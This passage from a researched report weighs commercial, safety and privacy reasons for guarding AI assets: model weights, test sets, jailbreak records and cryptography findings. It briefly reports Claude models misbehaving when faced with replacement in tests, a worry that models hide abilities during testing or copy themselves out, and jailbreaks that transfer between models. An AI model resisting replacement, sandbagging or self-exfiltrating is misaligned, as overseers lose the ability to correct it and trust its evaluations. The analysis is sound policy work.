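If the developer's strict tier covers assets with at least $50 million at stake, the weights qualify on commercial grounds for nine months. If an open model catches up after four months, they qualify on safety grounds for three months, and if it takes seven months, they qualify for six. In both cases the company would keep guarding the weights for commercial reasons after public safety no longer required it. If it takes 24 months, the weights qualify on safety grounds until month 23, more than a year after the commercial reason has ended.

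The half-life matters as much as the lag. C stays above a cut-off T for (half-life) × log₂(starting value ÷ T) months, which here is 3 × log₂(8) = 9 months. If the half-life were one month, C would reach the cut-off after three months. With a seven-month lag, only the safety rationale would then justify the strict tier for another three months.

The developer in the table knows L in advance, but a real one does not, and it should not lower its estimate of H just because time has passed. If there is a one-in-ten chance each month that someone will publish an equal model, the expected wait is ten months on the day of release, and still ten months a year later if nobody has published one. H therefore stays at $500 million until the open model appears, when it drops to zero.

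### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures L for general ability by combining many tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

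*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. For each major open release, it counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched the release's score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was on a par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap had grown to 93 days by December because nobody had published a better open model.

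These figures suggest that the weights of Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, soon lost their advantage over published models. Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch's index. Two months after its release, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores 146. The margins of error for these two scores overlap, but in April 2026 Moonshot published a model that scores 152. However, a general index does not test whether a model can help with weapons, which was among Anthropic's concerns.

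Cyberattacks allow a more direct comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave open and closed models 70 tasks ranging from novice to expert level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

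AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, so AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It considered the network results weaker evidence because they came from fewer tests, and it warned against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber ability.

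Barry reports a similar gap for Zhipu's later model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But the lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. This may be partly because developers can't train on private tests, and partly because some companies that run open models for testers run them badly.

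The lag can also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter limits on access to advanced chips and stronger defences against copying models through their outputs. In the example, even a nine-month lag would not make the hazard outlast the commercial value. With a nine-month lag and a half-life of one month, the hazard would outlast the commercial value by five months.

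### Biology and unreleased models

The average lag between closed and open models could be badly wrong for biology. Open developers compete for customers who want help with programming, and they may put less effort into biology or filter dangerous material out of the training data. An open model could then match an old closed model on general tests and still be much less useful to someone making a weapon. The lag in biology could also be shorter than average if the closed developer filtered its data and the open one did not.

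Leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These results are for the best models and do not show how quickly open models reach the same level. Defences also improve more slowly in biology than in software. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute.

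The published lags are too short for unreleased models because they are counted from release. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer finishes a model six months before selling it and an open model matches it four months after that, a thief could have gained something from the weights for ten months. Competitors also can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have made much of their progress by training on the outputs of Western models, though several of them deny it.

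Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of how long a restricted model keeps its lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. AISI described the advances in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen, and said it could not predict from its figures on how far open models lag whether they would match these advances.

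Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that similarly capable models had arrived. In their tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Defenders had meanwhile used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, so the delay, though short, had some value.

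Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and other evidence suggests that open models had not caught up completely. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, could not complete the hardest levels of exploit development and trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. In cybersecurity, restricting a model seems to have extended its lead by months, but there is no comparable case in biology.

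### What happens to old weights

Developers take old models off sale mainly because running them is expensive. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with their number. *Anthropic models*, an online list of the company's releases, now lists Opus 4 as retired and says that Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, as the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. The Decoder reported that Anthropic exempted Opus 3 from its usual shutdown because the model was popular, and has made no similar commitment for later models.

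After a model is retired from sale, copies of its weights may remain in the developer's backups and on the machines where researchers compare old models with new ones. Cloud companies that sell access to the model may hold copies in their own data centres, and versions adapted for particular customers may also exist. The developer has to track down each copy separately, and a cloud partner may follow a different timetable.

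An archived model is easier to guard than one on sale because no customer needs it. The developer can encrypt the weights, keep them offline and divide the key among several people. Strict protection costs less at this stage, so it is worth maintaining even when H is below the $50 million in the example. Neglect is a bigger problem than expense, because the engineers who ran the model move to newer ones and nobody checks who has opened the archive.

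### Keeping weights or deleting them

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that preserving weights will make retirement less alarming to future models. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Only the users' attachment has much to do with sales, so a developer that considered only commercial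 value could easily delete weights that Anthropic wants to keep.

Preserved weights also remain open to theft for as long as the company exists. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case but argues that it should not have committed to preservation. Developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. If Anthropic found that a model already on sale was extremely dangerous, keeping the weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy itself out. He also rejects adopting a policy to avoid provoking a model, because he thinks nobody should build a model that makes such a policy necessary.

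Securely deleting the weights would leave nothing to steal and end the cost of protecting them. If all the copies are encrypted, destroying the keys makes them unreadable. But the developer must be sure it has found every copy, and deletion does not affect copies already stolen. If stolen weights turned up years later, a developer that had deleted its own copy could not test the model to find out what the thief could do with it. It also could not restore the model for safety research.

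A commenter on Haggstrom's essay proposed a compromise in which researchers would study the dangerous model for a limited time in an offline, high-security facility and then delete it. Anthropic could meet most of Haggstrom's objection by adding such an exception to its promise. For an ordinary retired model, an offline archive seems better than deletion, because the remaining risk is small and deletion is permanent.

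The archive could also outlast its owner. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz points out that the promise covers only the company's lifetime, and suggests arranging for someone else to hold the weights until it is safe to release them. Otherwise, a failed company's creditors might want to sell the weights along with its other property.

### When protection ends under the EU's code

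The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter.

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to protect a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until its parameters (weights) are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. Each signatory also specifies which attackers its security should stop, taking into account the current and expected capabilities of its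 models.

Under this rule, the duty to protect weights depends on their hazard, regardless of the model's price, sales or retirement. In the example with a 24-month lag, the developer would still have to protect the weights at month 18, when C is only $6 million. With a four-month lag, the exemption would apply as soon as a stronger open model appeared, even though C would still be about $160 million. The company would then guard the weights for its own benefit. US export rules have treated models weaker than open ones in a similar way.

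The match is not exact, mainly because the exemption refers to "capabilities" without specifying which ones. If the word means overall ability, a model could lose its protection because an open model is better at mathematics and programming, even if the older model gives more help with biological weapons. If an open model has to be better at everything, few models will qualify for the exemption. A rule based on marginal hazard would compare only dangerous abilities.

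The code also differs from the hazard test in smaller ways. The duty continues even if better defences have made the old model useless to attackers. It also continues if the model is exactly equal to an open one, because the model is then not "inferior", although its weights add nothing. In both cases the weights are protected for longer than necessary, whereas comparing overall ability could end protection too soon.

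Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish many of the strongest open models, and they are not on the Commission's list of signatories to the code. Under the exemption, an American company's duty to protect an old model could therefore lapse because a Chinese company has published a better one. That is consistent with the hazard test, since attackers would have the better model whether or not the old one was protected. If no open model surpasses a covered Anthropic model, the company's duty under the code could last as long as the company does, because it has promised to keep the weights.

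### Are old models soon harmless?

A sceptic could accept the argument about the two curves and still think that H deserves little attention, because open models catch up within months. Attackers would have little reason to steal an old model when they could download a newer one and run it more cheaply. In AISI's network simulation, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

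Open models can already do real damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them. Defenders use newer models than the one a thief would steal, so they may already have found and fixed the flaws the old model could find.

This argument is strong for cyberattacks. It is weaker if the lag measured in private tests is accurate, and weaker still for a model with an unusual ability that open developers have not reproduced. In biology, the sceptic assumes that the general lag applies, which nobody has shown, and faster software fixes do not help against a pathogen.

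A thief can also improve an old model by giving it better tools or more training. But the same methods work on open models, so this matters only if the stolen model started out better than open models at the dangerous task.

Even a small chance that the sceptic is wrong can justify protection. Suppose the developer of a year-old model thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that open models still trail it in a dangerous area and will need another year to catch up. In the example, the expected hazard is then 10% of $600 million, or $60 million. That is enough to keep the weights in the strict tier, even though C has fallen to $25 million and open models have probably caught up.

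The developer can test its old model against the best open ones and remove the safety label if an open model does at least as well in every dangerous area. AISI notes that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. A developer that tested the same way would protect its old weights somewhat longer than necessary.

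## Dangerous assets with little commercial value

The weights of a superseded model were once worth a great deal to competitors, but other dangerous assets never had much commercial value. A test of how well a model can troubleshoot virus experiments attracts no customers, and neither does a list of prompts that got past a chatbot's safeguards. A developer that ranked its assets only by commercial loss, C, would put both in its lowest tier.

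Trade secret law protects these assets unevenly, because it requires information to have economic value from being secret. C is what the owner would lose, while the American definition depends on whether somebody else could profit from learning or using the information. An asset that earns its owner nothing can therefore qualify if a competitor would pay for it. It is less clear whether a profit that only a criminal could make should count.

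### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition does not depend on the information's commercial value. Bostrom's many types of hazard include an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that competitors obtain a firm's secrets, but most of the others have nothing to do with business.

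Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for specific details that are dangerous to disclose, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A developer can guard these much as it guards weights, by keeping the files on a few servers. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous to disclose because a capable person who hears it can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information that is already available could point attackers towards it. Secrecy can also draw attention, because outsiders may guess that a laboratory has found something if it abruptly stops publishing on a subject.

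The same information can also do good, so calling it hazardous does not settle whether to keep it secret.

### Test sets

To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to ask it questions whose answers might be useful for making one. More realistic tests contain information that is more useful to an attacker. Cyber tests can include working attacks on real software, and even questions without answers can show which steps experts find difficult.

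A leak also spoils the test, because models may learn the answers in training and a high score is then weak evidence of ability. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned the answers to a public set of hacking tasks in training. Test makers therefore have a reason for secrecy that is neither commercial nor, strictly speaking, about hazard.

A competitor would gain little from another developer's test set beyond what it saved on hiring experts to write its own. That saving might meet the economic value element of the legal test, but a developer could win that argument in court and still have a C close to zero. A company that sells testing services would have a stronger case, since customers pay for its questions.

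*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, on the theory that a model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. Experts removed sensitive questions before release, and the team took legal advice on US export controls.

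WMDP also tests "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The method needs a collection of texts containing that knowledge. The team published the cyber collection but made the biology one available only on request.

Publication let other researchers check the team's unlearning method, which had cut one small open model's biology score from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Later the same year, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al.) reported that training on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore most of the lost abilities. If the test had been private, researchers would probably have taken longer to find this weakness.

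Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) kept most of their *Virology Capabilities Test* private. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, many of them with images. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The team published its method and results and shares the questions with selected AI developers and researchers.

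It makes sense to keep the virology test more secret than WMDP. WMDP tests textbook-like knowledge, which may be a poor guide to whether a model could help in a laboratory. The virology test comes closer to measuring that ability, so its results are more informative and its questions are more dangerous to publish. However, the secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking the questions for errors.

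### Models without refusals and records of failed safeguards

Developers often keep a version of a model that they have trained to answer everything, because testers can't measure a dangerous ability in a model that refuses to use it. If the model is current, this version's weights are as valuable to a competitor as the public version's, so commercial secrecy already justifies strict protection. Losing them is not much more dangerous than losing the public version's weights, since a thief can remove the refusals from those.

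An outsider with one stolen employee password could question a model running without its safeguards. A cap on outgoing data would not stop them, because they would not need to copy any weights. This access would be worth little to a competitor, which could buy nearly the same service legally, so a developer that thought only about competition might protect the weight file well but the login poorly. Unguarded access can also arise without a theft. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had run contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters.

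Records of failed safeguards include jailbreaks that still work and defences that the developer tried and abandoned. The abandoned defences could qualify as trade secrets, like other failed experiments. A working jailbreak is harder to justify as a trade secret, because a leak might harm the developer's reputation but would not give competitors a useful method.

The jailbreak's hazard, H, may remain after the developer fixes its own product. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that text strings designed to defeat open models often worked on other companies' closed ones. A developer that removes the safety label from an old jailbreak as soon as its own product resists it could leave other companies' users exposed.

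### Training data withheld for safety

Some developers filter dangerous material out of their data before they train a model. The removed documents form a collection already sorted for relevance to weapons. The collection has no commercial value because the company has chosen not to train on it. Unless researchers need it, the simplest safeguard is to delete it and keep only the filter.

In biology, the data may be experimental results that no company owns. Evo 2's developers trained the open-weight model on DNA from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Many of those sequences are in public databases. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and recovered some of the missing predictive ability. Leaving data out of a model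 gives limited protection if others can obtain the data and train the model further.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal Science, therefore focuses on access to the data. It sets out five "biosecurity data levels", numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on the biosafety levels that determine laboratory precautions. Most biological data would stay open at the lowest level. Controls would tighten as data became more useful for teaching a model what makes a virus dangerous, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers would work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing environments.

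These levels rank data by hazard, not commercial value, so they would cover information that trade secret law usually does not. A drug company's unpublished experiments can easily qualify as trade secrets, but a university that runs experiments in order to publish them gets no economic value from keeping the results secret, however dangerous they are.

The main objection is that the same data help people design vaccines and track outbreaks. Restrictions could also push researchers towards foreign databases with weaker safeguards. The proposal is most convincing for new data that would be hard to reproduce, because restricting access to a sequence that thousands of people have already downloaded does little to reduce H.

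### Findings made by models

An unpatched software flaw is valuable to some people. The former defence-contractor manager whose exploits ended up with a Russian broker pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and his employer sold such tools. AI developers that report flaws to maintainers don't sell exploits, and once a maintainer publishes a fix, the flaw is no longer secret. The flaw's C may even be negative, since a company can advertise its model by announcing the flaws it found.

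Weaknesses in encryption pose the same problem on a larger scale. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time, and a faster way to solve one could weaken many systems at once. No single maintainer could fix this for everyone, so the maintainers of every affected system would have to replace their encryption.

Anthropic published some findings of this kind in July 2026. Its Mythos Preview model had improved the known attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither improvement affected systems in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the company gave advance copies to government and industry partners and coordinated the disclosure with HAWK's developers.

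### The lattice papers

On 16 November Anthropic shared drafts of further results with outside cryptographers and the US government. Rumours began before it published them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday Steve Weis, an Anthropic security engineer, linked to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). People took this as a hint, and he had to explain that the group was independent and that he wasn't announcing anything.

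Anthropic published four papers on Monday 30 November, based on work by unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explained that one of them described a quantum algorithm that could in theory attack the mathematics behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The government chose these standards to resist future quantum computers. They use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, with extra structure that makes the schemes faster.

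The result concerns how the number of steps in an attack grows with n, the size of each building block of the lattice. In the best earlier attacks, it grows roughly exponentially, so doubling n roughly squares it. In Anthropic's method, it grows as n raised to a power proportional to log n. If that power were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps only from 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ to 512⁹ = 2⁸¹. Under the earlier pattern, the same doubling would raise an attack of 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2²⁵⁶.

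The real exponent is much larger, partly because it also grows with the number of blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also gain security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, whereas the new method does best as n grows.

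Publishing these papers was an easy decision under the marginal-hazard test, because attackers already have more efficient methods, and even those are far from practical. The papers may still be an idea hazard, because they show that the extra structure is exploitable, and CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

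The handling of the release drew more criticism than the decision to publish. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). He had reassured cryptocurrency owners himself before the papers came out. During two weeks of partial secrecy, outsiders had enough information to worry but too little to judge the risk.

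### The two statements of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, made a disclosure that may be more serious. In a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies, in consultation with the companies, assessed that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

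In a more urgent statement of its own, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agency's guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken those methods, and it had never approved them for these networks. It left the lattice standards in place.

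The statements are compatible, since a discovery can be a poor tool for attackers today and still justify replacing equipment that will be in use for years. Gupta's account, that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some standards, goes further than what the officials said publicly.

Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the guidance the same day. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quoted Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he couldn't yet give all the details.

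### What nobody has confirmed

The agencies announced the private disclosures, but the content is not public. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a discovery other than those in Anthropic's lattice papers, according to the version of the article in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not name the companies, and the Journal could not establish how significant the findings were. The Financial Times also attributed the warning to unpublished work, by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two reports agree, but both rely on sources other than the official statements.

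On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. It had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about Anthropic began.

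As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. Drawing on the same reporting, Cornelißen (2026) adds in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* that OpenAI had already walled off its cryptography research, and that the NSA had been testing encryption standards with AI for months and keeping the results secret. These details are also unconfirmed.

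If the report is accurate, the NSA asked for something close to RAND's formal compartments. The reason would have been danger rather than commercial value, since neither company sells code-breaking. The companies could have refused a request, unlike an order under secrecy law. Anthropic later published the lattice papers, which the government had seen in draft, so any pause did not block every publication on the subject.

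A method for breaking encryption may also be much easier to steal than a model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of theft because AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking. A cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from taking a new algorithm that fits on a few pages, and an expert could remember the central idea.

### Who pays for protection

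In the spending model used earlier, a firm spends nothing on security until C + kH exceeds $50 million, where k is the share of the public harm H that it bears. If a test set has a C of zero and its theft would do $2 billion of harm, the firm spends nothing unless k exceeds 2.5%, even though spending about $37 million would be best for everyone.

A large developer can avoid most of that cost by storing the test set beside its newest weights, on servers already guarded for commercial reasons. This works only if the test set has its own access rules. If every engineer on the weights team can open it, it has little protection against insiders.

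Non-profits and universities write many of the tests and collect much of the biological data, but they have no such servers to share. An asset they keep on an ordinary office network might be as dangerous as anything at an AI company. Their funders could pay for security as part of each grant, or a government laboratory could hold the material for them. A test maker could also run its questions on a developer's model without handing them over, although the developer might still see the questions in its logs.

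Governments have the clearest reason to pay, because their citizens would suffer the harm. But an agency that also attacks foreign systems may prefer to use a weakness for a while before anyone fixes it. The NSA's public warning is some evidence that it gave weight to defence in this case. Outsiders can't check that judgement if the agency controls both the findings and the team that studies them.

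### The case for sharing

Defenders can't repair a flaw they don't know about, and repairing encryption is slow. In June 2026 President Trump set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving the government's most important systems to quantum-resistant methods, and 2035 for the whole transition. Keeping a secret for five years is far harder than keeping one for the 30 days Anthropic plans to allow for serious software flaws. Even a completed transition would not protect messages that adversaries have already copied and may decrypt later.

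How widely the discoverer of a weakness should share it depends on how much sharing speeds up the repair and how likely each recipient is to leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding the weakness themselves. If the discoverer tells no one, defenders take 24 months to replace the affected systems, and attackers have a 38% chance of finding the weakness before they finish. If the discoverer briefs 20 organisations, the replacement takes 12 months, but each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret immediately. The chance that attackers learn of the weakness before the replacement is complete falls to 29%. If the discoverer briefs 100 organisations and the replacement still takes 12 months, the chance rises to 52%, which is higher than if the discoverer had told no one. Under these assumptions, briefing reduces the risk only if no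 more than 48 organisations are told.

CIRG urged AI laboratories to report everything they tried as well as their successful attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack earns a developer nothing, but it helps the people who choose the next encryption standard. Anthropic has already provided some of this evidence through the three lattice papers that strengthened confidence and the attacks that found no improvement.

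Publishing such a list could help attackers, because if a laboratory announced that nine of ten systems had resisted and left out the tenth, they would know which one to target. The laboratory could instead give standards bodies the full list in confidence, then publish all ten results together once people had replaced any systems that failed.

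## User data and privacy law

In the earlier ranking of eight assets, user conversations came fifth by commercial loss and sixth by hazard. Neither measure includes the harm to a customer whose questions about depression or debt appear online. Under privacy law, the more a disclosure could hurt the people described, the more care a company owes them, even if the company would lose nothing and the public would be unaffected.

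### How European law ranks personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. It also applies to American developers that offer services to people in the European Union.

Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A company must weigh how likely a disclosure is and how badly it could hurt someone, and may consider the cost of protection. The article mentions encryption, regular testing and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Unlike RAND's levels, it does not list the attackers a company must be able to stop, so two companies with the same data can choose different protection and both comply.

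Article 9 of the GDPR puts some data in a higher class, including data on health, sex life, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice reads "health" broadly, and held in 2024 that the details customers enter when ordering medicines online are health data, even if they may be buying for someone else. By that reasoning, a question to a chatbot about the side effects of an antidepressant is probably health data too.

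One sensitive item can put a whole dataset in the higher class. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the entire set unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, restated this rule for AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

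The rule on sensitive data is hard to apply to chat logs, because a conversation about a holiday may mention a wheelchair or a pilgrimage, which can reveal the user's health or religion. A court in Cologne took a narrower view of the rule in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on users' public posts.

### Reporting a loss

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people as well, unless the stolen data were encrypted and the thief has no key.

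Unlike data breach laws, trade secret law did not require Google to tell anyone that Linwei Ding had copied its files. Owners of trade secrets often prefer to stay silent about a theft because publicity can embarrass them or show competitors what to look for. American securities rules may require a listed company to disclose a serious cyberattack, but only if it would matter to investors.

Privacy law treats secrecy about a leak differently because the people affected can often reduce the harm if they know about it. Someone whose conversations have leaked can change a password, warn a relative or recognise a blackmail attempt.

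The EU may soon require fewer data breach notices. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 under which companies would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The member states backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once it had agreed a position.

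If the change passes, regulators would hear about a breach only when the company rates the risk as high. Companies have an incentive to rate the risk as low, so some breaches that regulators now learn of would stay private.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. HIPAA, the best-known health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It gives a patient's notes strong protection in a clinic, but it usually does not cover the same facts when the patient types them into a general chatbot.

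California's consumer privacy law comes closer to the European approach. It defines a class of sensitive personal information that includes health data, requires companies to collect and keep no more than is reasonably necessary, and lets residents ask for their data to be deleted. If a company's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, each victim can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a financial loss. Since January 2026, a separate California law has generally given companies 30 days to notify residents of a breach.

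These breach rules mostly depend on combinations of data, such as a name with medical information. A leaked conversation that describes an illness but doesn't include a name may not be covered, even if a neighbour could easily recognise the writer.

A federal rule in force since April 2025, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), addresses a different harm. It restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of data about Americans. The fear is that these governments could use the data for blackmail, espionage and cyberattacks. The rule applies above these thresholds, which the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* sets out:

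| Data about Americans | Threshold over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name and a device number | 100,000 people |

Officials set lower thresholds for data they consider more dangerous per record. Selling data above the thresholds to a company in one of these countries is illegal, but an American firm can hire such a company as a supplier if the firm meets federal security requirements. The rule covers encrypted and anonymised data, as well as any quantity of data marketed as being about government staff. It excludes trade secrets and other information that does not relate to an individual.

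A Department of Justice rule ranks personal data partly for reasons of public safety, as China does in its state categories of data. The rule could cover a developer that employs Chinese contractors to label American users' conversations. However, it excludes personal communications, and it is unclear how far that exclusion applies to conversations with a chatbot. The rule does not require a company to tell users that their data was stolen.

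### A log of medical questions

Suppose a chatbot company keeps a log of 20,000 people's questions about symptoms, medicines and pregnancies, along with their account names, and someone posts the whole log online.

The commercial loss C is $2 million. About $0.2 million of this is business that a competitor would gain by training on the log, and the other $1.8 million is the loss from customers who leave. H is close to zero, because questions about headaches don't help anyone attack a hospital or make a pathogen.

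The privacy rationale requires a third quantity, P, the harm to the people in the log. In the example, 19,000 people suffer embarrassment and unwanted messages, a harm valued at $50 per person. Another 950 suffer harm valued at $2,000 per person, such as a serious fraud. The last 50 lose a job, face violence at home or suffer something equally bad, valued at $100,000 per person.

P = 19,000 × $50 + 950 × $2,000 + 50 × $100,000 = $7.85 million

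| Rationale | Loss | Tier | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | $2 million | Basic | Keep the log from competitors |
| Safety | About zero | Basic | Nothing beyond ordinary security |
| Privacy | $7.85 million | Strict | Limit and delete the data, and report a breach |

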